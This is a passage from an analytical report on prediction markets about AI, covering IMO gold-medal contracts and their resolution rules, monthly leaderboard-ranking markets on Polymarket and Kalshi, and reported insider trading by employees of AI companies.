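- Developers had to finish the AI before 15 July 2025 and could not adjust it after seeing the problems.
- It had to solve enough problems completely, with no partial credit, within the students' time limits.
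- A company could not make a hundred full attempts and report the best.
- Christiano would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible.

The July results fitted these terms well. Both models had earned all their points with complete proofs, so the ban on partial credit made no difference. Christiano also did not require the IMO to confirm OpenAI's score. The price jumped to 93% after OpenAI's announcement, although one commenter on Christiano's original post doubted that the result met the terms yet. According to a later comment there, the market resolved Yes, "with Paul confirming".

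Some copies of the market's page instead show the label "N/A" and the date 9 December. The label probably belongs to an unused version of the market in sweepcash, Manifold's former real-money currency. It cannot be the outcome of the play-money market, because Manifold already displayed it, next to a volume of zero, before the olympiad.

Polymarket settles contracts through UMA, a separate cryptocurrency system, rather than relying on the person who wrote the question. Someone proposes an outcome, which stands if nobody disputes it. If somebody does, holders of UMA's token vote. According to ChainSecurity's *Polymarket UMASportsOracle Audit*, UMA receives a title, a detailed description of how to resolve the question, and labels for the possible results of sports contracts. Voters therefore work mainly from the written text, and a trader who argues that everybody understood the question differently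 has a weak case.

Kalshi settles contracts itself, without a vote, under its rulebook and each contract's terms. Its olympiad contract relied on the Grand Challenge Committee and XTX Markets for verification, so a trader had to judge both whether a laboratory would get a result and whether those two bodies would recognise it.

### The 2026 contract

Polymarket opened a contract on the next olympiad, *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026?*, on 12 November 2025, almost four months after the two gold scores. It has the same rules as the 2025 contract, with new dates, and names the same two sources.

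At first traders thought Yes was likely: its price was 78 cents on 25 April 2026, according to *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026?*, a page on Orrery, which tracks Polymarket data. Orrery also warned that the resolution was ambiguous and that the order book held only about $2,600. Trading over the previous 24 hours came to $1.82.

With so little money in the order book, tiny trades could move the price a long way. Struct's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026?* lists a mid-May purchase of about $20 of Yes contracts. The buyer took all 26 contracts available at 71 cents and paid 83 cents for the last one and a half. About a day later, another trader bought five contracts at 61 cents, a drop that need not reflect any change in AI.

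By June the price was 82 cents, but Struct shows that the same account bought No at 18 cents in every recent trade at that price, so the market's estimate was in effect one trader's standing order. In the same month, a separate Polymarket contract on whether an AI would win the $5 million AIMO Prize before August was at about zero, according to Orrery's *The market moved*. An AI could still have won the prize later in the year, but hardly anyone seems to have bought Yes at 82 cents because they expected that.

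The olympiad ended in Shanghai on 20 July, and AI did better than the year before. Chen's *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (2026) reports that RedNote, a Chinese social-media company also known as Xiaohongshu, announced a perfect 42 for its model dots-note-3.0. AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* (2026) reports a second perfect score, by Huawei's system Celia. The companies went through the IMO's official judging. Only seven of the 666 students got full marks, according to GMA Network.

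The price of Yes then fell to 57 cents about nine days after the contest, according to Orrery, and to between 15 and 22 cents in August. A summary on Polymarket's page attributed the traders' confidence in No to "recent verified AI achievements". It then explained that no AI had formally registered as a contestant and that the IMO admits only students under 20.

The Grand Challenge's conditions are a further reason for doubt, because they require the model to be open source before the first day, and RedNote said only that it would make dots-note-3.0 open source "in the near future". The contract runs until 31 December 2026, and total volume was only $10,014 in August, so the price is a rough guide even to how the contract will resolve.

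### Forecasting AI or forecasting rules

All this suggests an objection to using such markets at all, which is that they forecast rules and not AI. The objection is easier to judge with the price split into two parts. If a contract never pays Yes without a gold score, and we ignore fees and the cost of waiting, then

price = P(score) × P(counts),

where P(score) is the chance that an AI reaches the gold score in time, and P(counts) is the chance that the contract pays Yes if one does.

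In spring 2025, a user of Manifold's broadest market pointed out that real-money markets were at 30% while Manifold was at 70%. Another user guessed that the real-money contracts required an open-source AI. If all traders agreed that P(score) was 70%, and Manifold's market was certain to count the score, the real-money price would imply a P(counts) of 0.30/0.70, or 43%. The two groups of traders also differed in other ways, so wording may explain only part of the gap. But someone who quoted the 30% as the chance of AI reaching gold could have been off by a factor of more than two.

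In August, P(score) for the 2026 contract was 1, so the entire price was a forecast of how the contract would resolve. In June, P(score) was at most 1, so a price of 82 cents implied a P(counts) of at least 82%. The rules did not change between June and August. The most likely explanation for the June price is that early buyers relied on the contract's title rather than its rules.

A related criticism applies even to well-written contracts. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* calls IMO medals "a fickle metric", because the cutoff depends on how well the students do and the problems that are hard for AI differ from those that are hard for students. DeepMind's 2024 score just missed gold but would have earned it under the 2021 cutoff, though its systems might have done worse on the 2021 problems. A contract on gold is therefore partly a bet on which problems the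 organisers choose.

In remarks reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), the mathematician Terence Tao imagined a team leader who changes the test conditions by giving students several days, rewriting the questions, offering hints, letting the team work together, or submitting only its best answers. Students who might miss bronze under normal conditions could reliably reach gold under some of these. The leader could also withdraw the team after a failure so that nobody hears of it. Christiano's conditions cover the time limit, the rewriting and the repeated attempts. None of the contracts covers unreported failures, and one success by any company is enough for Yes, so a Yes gives little idea of how reliably AI could succeed.

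The reply to the objection is that nobody can score a forecast without such rules. Yudkowsky's original statement was about the "technical capability existing by end of 2025", which could have led to endless argument over what a model had seen in training. "Built before the olympiad" is much easier to check, but it changes the forecast slightly. Christiano had put gold at 8%, and said he would have given about 10% if companies could attempt the 2025 problems until the end of the year.

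The reply is convincing for Manifold's broadest market, where the detailed rules described roughly what people mean by an AI reaching gold. It is not convincing for the Polymarket and Kalshi contracts, which had shorter rules and left the decision to bodies with other purposes. A 30% forecast gets a good Brier score if we record the outcome as No and a poor one if we record it as Yes. Both scores are correct, but only the second measures how well someone predicted the gold score. A comparison with experts who answered a question about AI reaching gold has to use contracts that covered the same event.

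### Checks before quoting a price

A few checks catch most of these problems:

- Read the full rules and look up every source they name. If a source has its own entry conditions, or may never comment on the event, the price includes that risk.
- Look for later clarifications. Manifold changed the title of the Christiano–Yudkowsky market from "by 2025" to "by the end of 2025" in July 2024, and Christiano's most important conditions were in the comments.
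- Separate the deadline for the achievement from the deadline for reporting it. A company may keep a result secret for months.
- Record the date and the kind of price. One copy of Polymarket's 2026 page showed 15% at the top, 22% further down, and a 78.5% chance of No in its summary.
- Look at the order book and the latest trades. If $20 can move the price by 12 cents, a change from one week to the next may mean nothing.
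- Find the closest similar contract. If its price is very different, look for the clause that could explain the gap before assuming that one group of traders is wrong.

It also helps to quote the condition along with the number. In August 2026, it would have been accurate to write that traders gave a 20% chance that Polymarket's contract would count AI's gold-level scores, but badly misleading to write that they gave AI a 20% chance of olympiad gold.

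## How the price of an olympiad gold moved from 2022 to July 2025

Manifold has the longest record of prices on an AI olympiad gold. The Christiano–Yudkowsky market opened in early 2022 and ran through four olympiads. The any-AI market opened in 2024 and accepted a gold score by any system, but only on the 2025 problems.

| Date | Christiano–Yudkowsky market | Any-AI market | News around that time |
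|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | 58%, then 40% | | The market opens |
| Late July 2024 | About 69% | | DeepMind's systems score 28, one point below gold |
| Autumn 2024 | About 70% | | OpenAI releases o1 |
| Early 2025 | 81–85% | 77% (31 January) | OpenAI has announced o3 |
| Spring 2025 | | 69% | Leading models score under 5% on the US olympiad |
| 24–25 May 2025 | 69% | 51–52% | Google has announced Deep Think |
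| 7 June 2025 | 58% | 45% | |
| 1 July 2025 | | 44% | |
| 12 July 2025 | 45% | | |
| Just before 19 July 2025 | About 26% | | The contest is over and no laboratory has reported a score |
| 19 July 2025 | 93% | | OpenAI announces 35 points |

The prices with an exact date before 19 July come from dated copies of Manifold's pages. The others come from undated copies and from what people wrote at the time, so their timing is approximate. The table can also miss short-lived highs and lows.

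### From 58% to 85%

Christiano had put the chance of an AI gold by 2025 at 8% and Yudkowsky at more than 16%, but the market on their disagreement opened far above both figures. In a comment on Christiano's post, a trader reported betting the price down from 58% to 40% and called this a steal, but complained that the mana would be locked up for years. If the trader thought the true chance was 10%, a No share bought at 0.60 mana would be worth 0.90 on average, a gain of 50%, but only about 11% a year over almost four years. Manifold was a few months old at most and still had few users, and another commenter remarked on the market's "odd behavior at first". The opening price is therefore very weak evidence of what people expected from AI.

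The largest rise came in July 2024. Manifold labels some comments with price changes, and it shows a rise of 20 points beside a leaked article, later retracted, reporting that DeepMind had reached silver level, and another 30 points beside the official announcement, Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). The price afterwards was about 69%. If the two labels describe separate moves, the price had been near 20% before the leak, not far from Yudkowsky's figure. A rise of that size was reasonable because, according to *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025), no AI system could earn a single point at the olympiad in 2023, and a year later DeepMind was one point short of gold with another contest to come.

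Traders then spent the autumn arguing about why the price was not higher. On Manifold, one of them listed three ways AI could miss gold: the 2025 problems might suit AI badly, DeepMind might fail to cut its computing time from days to four and a half hours per paper, or it might decide that another attempt was not worthwhile. When OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, one trader took it as proof that olympiad mathematics needed only more thinking time. Another replied that time was the constraint. Large standing orders also held the price in place. At different points that autumn, one user offered to buy Ṁ10,000 of Yes at 70% and another offered to buy Ṁ10,000 of No at 72%.

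OpenAI announced o3, a stronger reasoning model, in December 2024. Manifold shows a 7-point rise next to a discussion of whether o3-mini, the smaller version, could already reach gold on the 2024 problems. The price reached 85% early in 2025, which one trader on Manifold called "a pretty crazy vibeshift compared to a year ago". By then, a Ṁ5,000 purchase raised the price only from 81% to 82%.

In February, DeepMind published a paper on AlphaGeometry 2, which had solved 42 of the 50 olympiad geometry problems set since 2000. Some traders on Manifold thought this was a new advance until one of them noticed that DeepMind had used the same system the previous July. When someone else asked why the price had not reacted to other recent progress, the reply was that it was probably "already priced in".

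### The fall in spring 2025

American students took the USA Mathematical Olympiad, which helps select the national team, on 19 and 20 March. Researchers gave its problems to leading large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, and all of them scored below 5%. The any-AI market was at 77% at the end of January and at 69% soon after their paper appeared.

Traders disagreed about whether this result deserved any reaction. One trader on Manifold pointed out that LLMs had learned mathematics mostly from problems with a short final answer, so they had picked up shortcuts that fail when a grader reads the whole proof. Most traders thought the winner was more likely to be a system like AlphaProof, which writes its proofs in a formal language that a computer can check. The trader who had posted the paper agreed that LLMs "were never the most likely avenue", but thought it should still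 temper the enthusiasm on Manifold.

Scores soon improved. On 2 April, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 25% on the same problems, although the same sceptic suspected that it had seen them in training. In May, Google announced that Deep Think, an unreleased mode of that model that spends longer on each problem, had reached 49%. Yet the any-AI price kept falling, to 63%, then 51%, and 45% in early June. Weak scores on the US olympiad can explain little more than the first few points of this decline.

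The passing of time doesn't explain it either. In a contract on whether something will happen by December, each week without news should lower the price because less time remains. An olympiad gold could only come from the July problems, so a quiet week in May mattered only as a hint about whether laboratories were preparing. Shortly before the contest, Epoch AI (2025) found it surprising that Google had published almost nothing about AlphaProof since 2024, despite several well-known competitions where it could have demonstrated the system. Google might have lost interest in the project, or found further progress too expensive.

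Traders who sold in June had other reasons too. Commenters on Manifold mentioned a new paper on programming contests, in which LLMs gave confident but wrong justifications, and suspected that people proposing olympiad problems would first check that current models failed on them. One trader bought Ṁ500 of No after listening to an interview with Terence Tao, reasoning that Tao might have inside information. These reasons were weak. For example, students have no access to AI during the contest, as another user replied, so the organisers had little reason to design problems that it would fail.

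The larger market, on the Christiano–Yudkowsky bet, fell partly because its rules became clearer. On 25 May, related questions listed beside Manifold's *When would AI first get a gold medal or equivalent in IMO* showed it at 69% and the any-AI market at 52%. If the larger market was sure to pay whenever the any-AI market did, its extra 17 points came from the 48% of cases without a timely gold score. Traders must then have given it about a 35% chance (17/48) of paying in those cases, for example because Yudkowsky accepted a later attempt on the same problems. By 12 July, Christiano had published his detailed conditions, and the larger market was at 45%, almost the same as the any-AI market's 44% on 1 July. It had lost 24 points in seven weeks, while the any-AI market had lost about 8. Most of the difference probably reflects the clearer contract rather than lower expectations of AI.

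Hardly any traders doubted that AI would win gold eventually, and on the same day in May, a Manifold market on gold by 2027 was at 92%. They disagreed about whether it would happen in July 2025 and which AI would do it. In early July, a Manifold market on a model published before the contest winning gold was at 12%, about a quarter of the price for any AI winning. Only nine people had traded in that market, but the price suggests that they expected any gold to come from an unpublished system.

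### The dates on Metaculus

Metaculus is a forecasting site that combines users' probabilities and dates into a community estimate, with no money staked. Its main olympiad question, *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal*, opened in March 2021. A circulated series of yearly medians for the question runs 2043, 2029, 2028 and 2026. The last figure is correct, since Metaculus showed a median of July 2026 from 281 forecasters in October 2024. The earlier three are secondhand and less reliable.

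The Metaculus series covers only open-source AI, so its median of 2026 was not a forecast of when OpenAI or Google would reach gold, and their scores in July 2025 did not show it to be a year too late. In October 2024, the forecasters gave a 25% chance of an open-source gold by March 2025 and a 50% chance by July 2026, which puts their chance for July 2025 between 25% and 50%. Manifold's estimate of 70% that autumn was for any system, open-source or not, so it is compatible with the lower Metaculus estimate.

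A second question, Metaculus' *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad*, is closer to what happened, though it still excludes the experimental models that reached gold. In December 2024, its median forecast was November 2025. By 4 July 2025, the median had moved about two months later, to 10 January 2026. Manifold's prices fell over the same half-year, so the pessimism was not limited to people trading mana. But the December median came from just 15 forecasters, and the median for open-source AI barely changed.

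### Seventy per cent and thirty per cent

In spring 2025, a trader noticed that Manifold priced an olympiad gold at about 70% while real-money markets priced it at 30%. Part of the gap came from wording, because Kalshi and Polymarket relied on outside bodies that might not recognise a gold score.

Tied-up money and fees can explain only a small part of the gap. A contract that ends in December ties up money for about eight months. If traders could earn 4% a year elsewhere, this lowers the value of a 70-cent contract by about 2 cents. Kalshi's general fee is about 1.5 cents at a price of 30 cents. That leaves more than 35 points for wording and real disagreement about AI.

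Someone who believed Manifold's 70%, and was sure that a gold score would count, could have bought Yes at 30 cents and expected to more than double their money. Apparently few people bought enough to raise the price. Some may have read the rules and doubted that a gold score would count, while others may have trusted Manifold's number less once dollars were involved. Manifold's own staff closed the real-money version of the Christiano–Yudkowsky market because its criteria were "not really good enough" for that purpose.

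In mid-July, Manifold's price fell to about 26%, close to the real-money traders' 30 cents. The similarity is more likely a coincidence than a sign that those traders had been ahead of everyone else, since their price also reflected the risk that a gold score would not count.

### The last week

The market price of an olympiad gold was about 50% a week before OpenAI's announcement and about 26% just before it. These figures come from a single contemporary account, but the 45% price on 12 July is consistent with them. Within days, people were arguing about whether the fall had been a mistake.

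The critics base their case on how quickly AI models reach near-maximum scores on benchmarks. MathArena tested public models on the new problems right after the contest. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.55%, o3 16.67% and Grok 4 11.9%, and Gemini averaged five points out of seven on one problem. The critics argued that a model that already gets 30% has most of the abilities it needs, and that its developers can usually raise the score quickly with more training and computing power. Traders miss this because they judge models as they would students, who may need years of practice to go from 30% to 80%, while the next AI model may need only months.

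This is a good reason to expect gold soon, but a weaker reason to expect it from models that laboratories had finished by 15 July. Gemini's 31.55% is about 13 points out of 42, and the cutoff turned out to be 35, which required five perfect proofs. If a model has an 80% chance of a perfect proof on each of five problems, and the chances are independent, it gets all five only 33% of the time. At 90% per problem, it gets them 59% of the time. The critics were also writing after the result. One of them had recently used the same reasoning to bet on ARC-AGI-2, another AI benchmark, then sold after learning that the contract's rules excluded the leading commercial models.

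In the traders' defence, the lack of announcements was evidence for No. Nobody had reported high scores on the US olympiad in March, apart from Google's late announcement about Deep Think, and nobody had said they would attempt the IMO. Much of the probability of No therefore came from the chance that no company would try, which became more likely when the contest ended and no announcement followed.

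The size of the fall makes it possible to check this defence. Suppose the chance of gold was 50% before the contest, and that silence was certain if no AI had reached it. Let *s* be the chance that a successful laboratory would still be silent three days later. After three silent days, the chance of gold is

0.5*s*/(0.5*s* + 0.5) = *s*/(1 + *s*).

This equals 26% when *s* is 0.35, so traders would have had to believe that a successful laboratory had a 65% chance of making its result known within three days. If they had thought silence after a success was 80% likely, the price should have fallen only to 44%.

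The lower figure for *s* is hard to justify. DeepMind announced its 2024 result more than a week after the students sat the papers. In 2025, the IMO asked the companies working with it to wait until 28 July, although most traders may not have known this. Leaks were also less likely than they might seem. Three people at OpenAI reached gold level in two months, according to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*. According to the announcement that Willison reproduced, their model was experimental and OpenAI planned no release at that level for several months.

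MathArena also published results that week showing that the public models could not win even bronze, a finding that *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) cites. If *s* was 0.8, those results would have to be more than twice as likely if no AI would win gold than if one would to bring the price down to 26%. That seems too much, since it was well known that laboratories had better models than they had released. The months of silence before the contest were a fair reason for doubt, but traders probably overreacted to the last few days.

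### Five easier problems and one brutal one

Even a trader who knew exactly how good the unreleased models were could not have been sure of the result, because it also depended on which problems were set. Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, rates the difficulty of olympiad problems on a scale called MOHS. Epoch AI used his ratings to compare the 2025 problems with those AI had already solved.

| Problem | Subject | MOHS rating | Result for the gold-level LLMs |
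|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | Solved, with long algebra in place of a short visual argument |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | Solved by long calculation |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Solved by the obvious approach |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Solved by the obvious approach |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Solved by the obvious approach |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | Not solved |

An olympiad usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. The 2025 olympiad had only one hard problem, but Chen has rated just two others since 2000 as equally "brutal". Only one other year since 2000 had at least five problems rated 25 or lower. AI had already solved problems rated higher than that, with Deep Think solving one rated 30 on the US olympiad and AlphaProof one rated 40 at the 2024 IMO. Epoch AI concluded that the gold scores mainly reflected an advance in reliability, because each model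 could submit only one answer per problem and made no serious mistake on five of them.

*Aristotle* (2025) describes a third AI system, from the company Harmonic, that also solved problems 1 to 5 and failed on problem 6. Unlike the two LLMs, it wrote its proofs in a formal language. Since three different systems solved the same five problems, the gap in difficulty between those five and the sixth is a more natural explanation for the score than the details of any one system.

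With a more typical set of problems, the models could easily have missed gold. If problem 3 had been as hard as usual and they had failed on it, they would have had 28 points from four complete solutions, which was enough for gold in only three of the ten contests before 2025. They might have solved a harder problem 3, since nobody knows how far beyond a rating of 25 they could go. Easy problems also raise students' scores and therefore the gold cutoff, as happened in 2025, which limits how much they help an AI.

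Epoch AI's forecasts from before the contest show how hard the details were to predict. Epoch AI gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold if Google published a result. If AlphaProof were the only realistic route to gold, a market price of 45% would imply a 64% chance (0.45/0.70) that Google would publish one. Epoch AI also gave a 60% chance that the best LLM would solve three problems, but only a 5% chance that an LLM would either show real creativity or solve problem 3 or 6, which are normally the hardest of each day. Google then reached gold with an LLM, and both its model and OpenAI's solved problem 3. The 5% event happened mostly because problem 3 was unusually easy for its position.

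Before 15 July, traders had to guess what the problems would be, so a price near 50% was defensible. From 16 July anyone could read all six, and a trader with olympiad experience could see that fairly direct methods would solve problems 3, 4 and 5. That was a reason to buy Yes while the price was falling to 26%. The main reason to hesitate was that none of the public models on MathArena had solved problem 1, the easiest of the six for students.

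## Markets on which company's model ranks first

The olympiad contracts were a small part of the betting on AI. Trading in AI prediction markets reached about $20 million in August 2025, the month after the two gold scores, according to *Gamblers now bet on AI models like racehorses* (Raab, 2025). A large share of it was on which company's model would rank first on a public leaderboard on a set date, a question that Polymarket and Kalshi list again every month. Some company's model always ranks first, so these contracts pay out on schedule and build up a record much faster than contracts on a yearly contest can.

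### One contract from listing to payout

Polymarket's contract for August 2025 covered the month in which OpenAI released GPT-5. It was really a group of contracts, one per company, so a trader could buy Yes or No on Google, OpenAI, xAI or DeepSeek, among others. Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of August?* reproduces the rules, which work like this:

1. The contract relies on Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The votes determine each model's Arena Score.
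2. Polymarket reads the scores at noon Eastern Time (ET) on 31 August, with "style control" off. Style control is a statistical correction for people's tendency to prefer long, neatly formatted answers.
3. Yes pays $1 for the company that owns the model with the highest score. Yes on any other company pays nothing.
4. If two models have the same score, the company that comes first in the alphabet wins, so Google would beat xAI.

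Google had the top score, and holders of Yes on Google collected their dollar.

The rules have since become longer, and the two exchanges now offer rather different bets. DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026) describes the rules for December 2026. DeFi Rate advertises sign-up offers for these exchanges, but its figures come from the exchanges' data.

| | Polymarket | Kalshi |
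|---|---|---|
| Each contract names | A company | A single model |
| Time of reading on 31 December | Noon ET | 10 a.m. ET |
| Ranking | "Rank" column | "Rank (UB)" |
| Tie-breaks, in order | Arena Score, then alphabetical order of companies | Arena Score, number of votes, earlier release |

"UB" stands for upper bound. A model's rank is one plus the number of models that beat it by more than the margin of error, so several models can tie for first and the tie-breaks matter. If Arena is offline at noon, Polymarket waits until it comes back. Votes keep coming in after the leaderboard is checked, but Kalshi's terms for this type of contract, *TOPMODEL*, exclude any revision made after the contract expires.

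In practice, Kalshi and Polymarket differ most in how they handle models that have no contract. In October 2026 Google won on Polymarket, but none of the three models listed on Kalshi came first. All three contracts settled No, so a trader who had bought Yes on each would have lost the entire stake. All the listed Kalshi contracts also settled No in July and September. Polymarket's markets on individual models include an "Other" option that covers any model without its own contract, according to Struct's *Will Claude Opus 4.7 Thinking have the best AI model*. Because an unlisted Claude model could come first, neither the Kalshi price of one Claude model nor the sum of the prices of all the listed ones gives Anthropic's chance of winning.

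### Volumes and a simple rule to beat

The monthly leaderboard contracts are much larger than Polymarket's 2025 olympiad contract, which drew about $1 million from 929 traders, as DeFi Rate's figures show:

| Months | Winner on Polymarket | Polymarket volume | Kalshi volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 – January 2026 | Google | $87.9 million | $3.5 million |
| February – September 2026 | Anthropic | $109.7 million | $8.3 million |
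| October 2026 | Google | $4.2 million | $0.1 million |

That averages $13.5 million a month on Polymarket. In August 2025, the Google contract alone had 3,554 traders, according to Struct's *Will Google have the top AI model on August 31*.

Some of this volume has little to do with forecasting. PolymarketScan's *Which company has best AI model end of 2025?* breaks the total down by company. Microsoft, priced at 0.1%, had the largest volume at $8.7 million, more than twice the $4.2 million on Google, which won. Tencent, also at 0.1%, had $4.1 million. At such prices, a few dollars buy thousands of contracts, and traders may also have bought nearly certain No contracts for a tiny return.

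A Kalshi spokesperson quoted in PYMNTS's *AI Model Betting Is the New Fantasy Football* called the company's markets "extremely efficient" and "a source of truth", including on AI progress. At the time, Kalshi gave Gemini a 58% chance of being the best AI at the end of 2025, and a Gemini model finished first. But the winner on Polymarket changed only twice in 15 months, so a forecaster who knew nothing about AI and always named the previous month's winner would have been right in 12 of the 14 months from September 2025 to October 2026. Traders' records are evidence of skill only if they beat that rule.

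Traders also have to beat the simple rule early in the month, because later on anyone can look up who is leading. On 24 November 2026, with six days left, Google was at 97.25% on Polymarket and had the top three models on the leaderboard. Mid-October is a better test. Anthropic had won eight months in a row, so the simple rule favored it, but Polymarket gave Google 70% and Anthropic 23%, according to the Taiwanese news report *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場* (吳, 2026). Google won, so traders did better than the rule that month. One month is weak evidence, though, and traders could already see half of October's votes.

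### The launch of GPT-5

A new model can change the leader within days, so prices tend to move sharply around launches. When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, one of the main questions, according to Goldman (2025) in *Will GPT-5 let OpenAI break away from the pack?*, was whether it would make OpenAI the undisputed leader again.

For a while, Polymarket's traders thought OpenAI would probably have the top AI model on August 31. Accrue's *Will OpenAi have the top AI model on August 31?* lists the average prices at which some of the leading traders bought. One account bought No at 26.8 cents, when Yes was selling for about 73 cents, and another bought No at 97.8 cents, when Yes was worth about 2 cents. Other accounts bought Yes at 52, 39, 24, 18 and 16 cents. Yes ended at zero, and the account that had paid 52 cents still held 1,342 contracts, a loss of about $700.

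These purchases are undated, so they show how far the price fell, but not how much of the fall came on launch day. Raab describes a trader who made $10,000 in a few hours in early August, which suggests that prices in some AI markets moved very quickly around then.

A fall from 73% to almost nothing doesn't necessarily mean that traders made a mistake. Before a launch, the price is an average over the ways the new model might turn out. Once people can use the model and vote on it, most of that uncertainty disappears, and the price has to move close to 0 or 100%. If traders price many launches at 73% and are well calibrated, about 27% of those contracts will fall to almost nothing.

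Most launches affect the odds less. When Meta released its Muse Wonder models in October 2026, its market-implied chance of winning that month rose only from about 1.5% to 3.5%, according to 吳.

### The LiveBench contract

Kalshi also has a longer-running market on which company's model will have the highest "Coding Average" on LiveBench, a benchmark that changes its questions regularly so that models can't memorise the answers. Kalshi will read the table at 10 a.m. ET on 31 December 2026 and ignore later corrections. It offers contracts on nine companies, and all nine pay nothing if any other company comes first.

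| Date in 2026 | Forecast | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Kalshi traders | 49% | 28% | 11% |
| March | Octagon AI's model | 37.2% | 22.9% | 25% |
| June | Kalshi traders | 62% | 31% | 6% |
| Late August | Kalshi traders | Nearly 60% | | |
| Late August | Panel of eight | 35.0% | 36.7% | |

The March figures come from Octagon AI, which publishes computer-generated forecasts of Kalshi contracts. The June prices come from Solflare's *Which AI company will have the best coding model*. The August figures, which include the most recent reported price, come from *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026), an article by the Taiwanese news outlet 商傳媒 (Sun Media).

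In August, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the table with 85.99 points, about two points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Traders apparently expected that lead to last, but the panel put more weight on what OpenAI might still release. Seven of its eight members pointed out that the GPT-5.6 series had no model under the Codex name, OpenAI's brand for coding, and thought such a model was the most likely thing to change the order before the end of the year.

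The panel also gave companies without a contract a 9.5% chance of ranking first. One of them, Abacus.AI, was already fifth with 82.47 points. This risk lowers the fair price of every contract, but it can't explain the gap between the panel and the traders. Excluding cases in which an unlisted company wins raises the panel's figure for Anthropic only from 35% to 38.7% (35/90.5). Still, traders seem to have neglected the risk. The three prices from June add up to 99 cents, which leaves 1 cent for the six other listed companies and all unlisted ones.

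It is unclear whether the panel consisted of people, so this may not be a disagreement between the betting public and experts. 商傳媒 compiled its article from foreign reports and names neither those reports nor the eight panel members. It describes the members as an "AI panel" of experts, and explains in brackets that this means specialists who assess questions about AI. That explanation could be an editor's misreading of a report about a panel of AI models.

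Two details suggest this. The median of eight answers is the average of the middle two, so it could not be 36.7% if everyone answered in whole percentages, as people usually do. Nine days earlier, 商傳媒 had also published a story about how three AI models disagreed over which Japanese company would have the highest market value at the end of the year. Neither detail is conclusive, but the 35% should not count as an expert forecast until someone identifies the members.

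Both August figures are also out of date. On 18 November, Google launched Gemini 4 Neon, which it promotes partly for coding, and Arena added two of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models to its coding rankings around the same time.

### What first place measures

The price of a rank contract reflects which company traders expect to lead, and it gives almost no information about how far AI has come. Prices could stay the same even if every company's models improved tenfold overnight, since the order might not change, and each month's contract would still have a winner if progress stopped altogether.

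The lead can also be tiny. On 24 November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first on Arena with 1,539 points and its Gemini 4 Argon second with 1,528. Arena's scores work like chess ratings, so the expected share of comparisons that the higher-rated model wins is

1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)),

where *d* is the difference in points. With a difference of 11, the share is 51.6%. On Kalshi, that would be enough for a contract on Carbon to pay $1 and one on Argon to pay nothing, although users could hardly tell the two apart.

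A model counts only if it is on the leaderboard when the leaderboard is read, so a company's best model does not count toward a December contract if it is released on 2 January. The two kinds of contract can therefore differ widely. At the end of August 2025, a Yes bet on OpenAI having the best model paid nothing, six weeks after the company's olympiad gold. The olympiad model could not count because OpenAI had not yet released it.

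This makes leaderboard contracts a poor substitute for milestone contracts when comparing markets with expert forecasts. They are more useful for studying how quickly traders react to public information and whether some of them have private information.

### Insiders

Employees of an AI company may know a release date weeks in advance and may have seen the new model's internal test results. Leaderboard staff could see a score before it is published. Such knowledge is most valuable in contracts on release dates, where one company controls the outcome. It helps less with bets on rank, because a Google employee may know when the next Gemini will come out but not what Anthropic is about to release or how users will vote.

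In February 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI had fired an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets such as Polymarket, as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. A spokesperson said that OpenAI's rules against staff using such information for personal gain cover prediction markets. The company did not reveal who the employee was or what the trades were about.

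There may have been many more cases of insider trading. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* describes an analysis by the data company Unusual Whales, which flagged 77 positions in 60 accounts as suspicious, including bets on the release dates of GPT-5 and the video generator Sora. Thirteen new accounts bet more than $309,000 before OpenAI launched its web browser, according to VCPost's *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026).

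Outsiders can also work out a release date, so a well-timed bet from a new account doesn't prove insider trading. A few days before GPT-5 came out, Polymarket traders put the chance of a release by 10 August at 75%. Digital Money Box's *Betting Markets Suggest Open AI Will Release GPT-5 This Week* mentions speculation that insiders made some large purchases. But it also lists public clues, such as press leaks and comments by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that could have justified the price on their own.

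The best-documented case of alleged insider trading involves an AI company but not an AI contract. In May 2026, US prosecutors charged Michele Spagnuolo, a software engineer at Google, with fraud and money laundering. They allege that he looked up confidential search data and then risked about $2.75 million on Polymarket, mostly on who would top Google's list of the most-searched people of 2025. He made a profit of about $1.2 million, according to U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York's *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*. Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026) reports that he asked the court in September to dismiss the charges. If the prosecutors' theory succeeds in court, it would presumably also cover an employee who bets on a secret release date.

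Kalshi's LiveBench contract bars trading by anyone who works for LiveBench or has important non-public information about the result. Kalshi sometimes acts on such rules. It accused a video editor working for the YouTuber MrBeast of insider trading, and the editor's employer then fired them, according to Pollard (2026), *MrBeast fired video editor after the predictions market Kalshi accused the employee*. Polymarket has referred dozens of its traders to the US Justice Department, according to Tupikova (2026), *Polymarket Referred Dozens of Its Own Traders to the Justice Department*.

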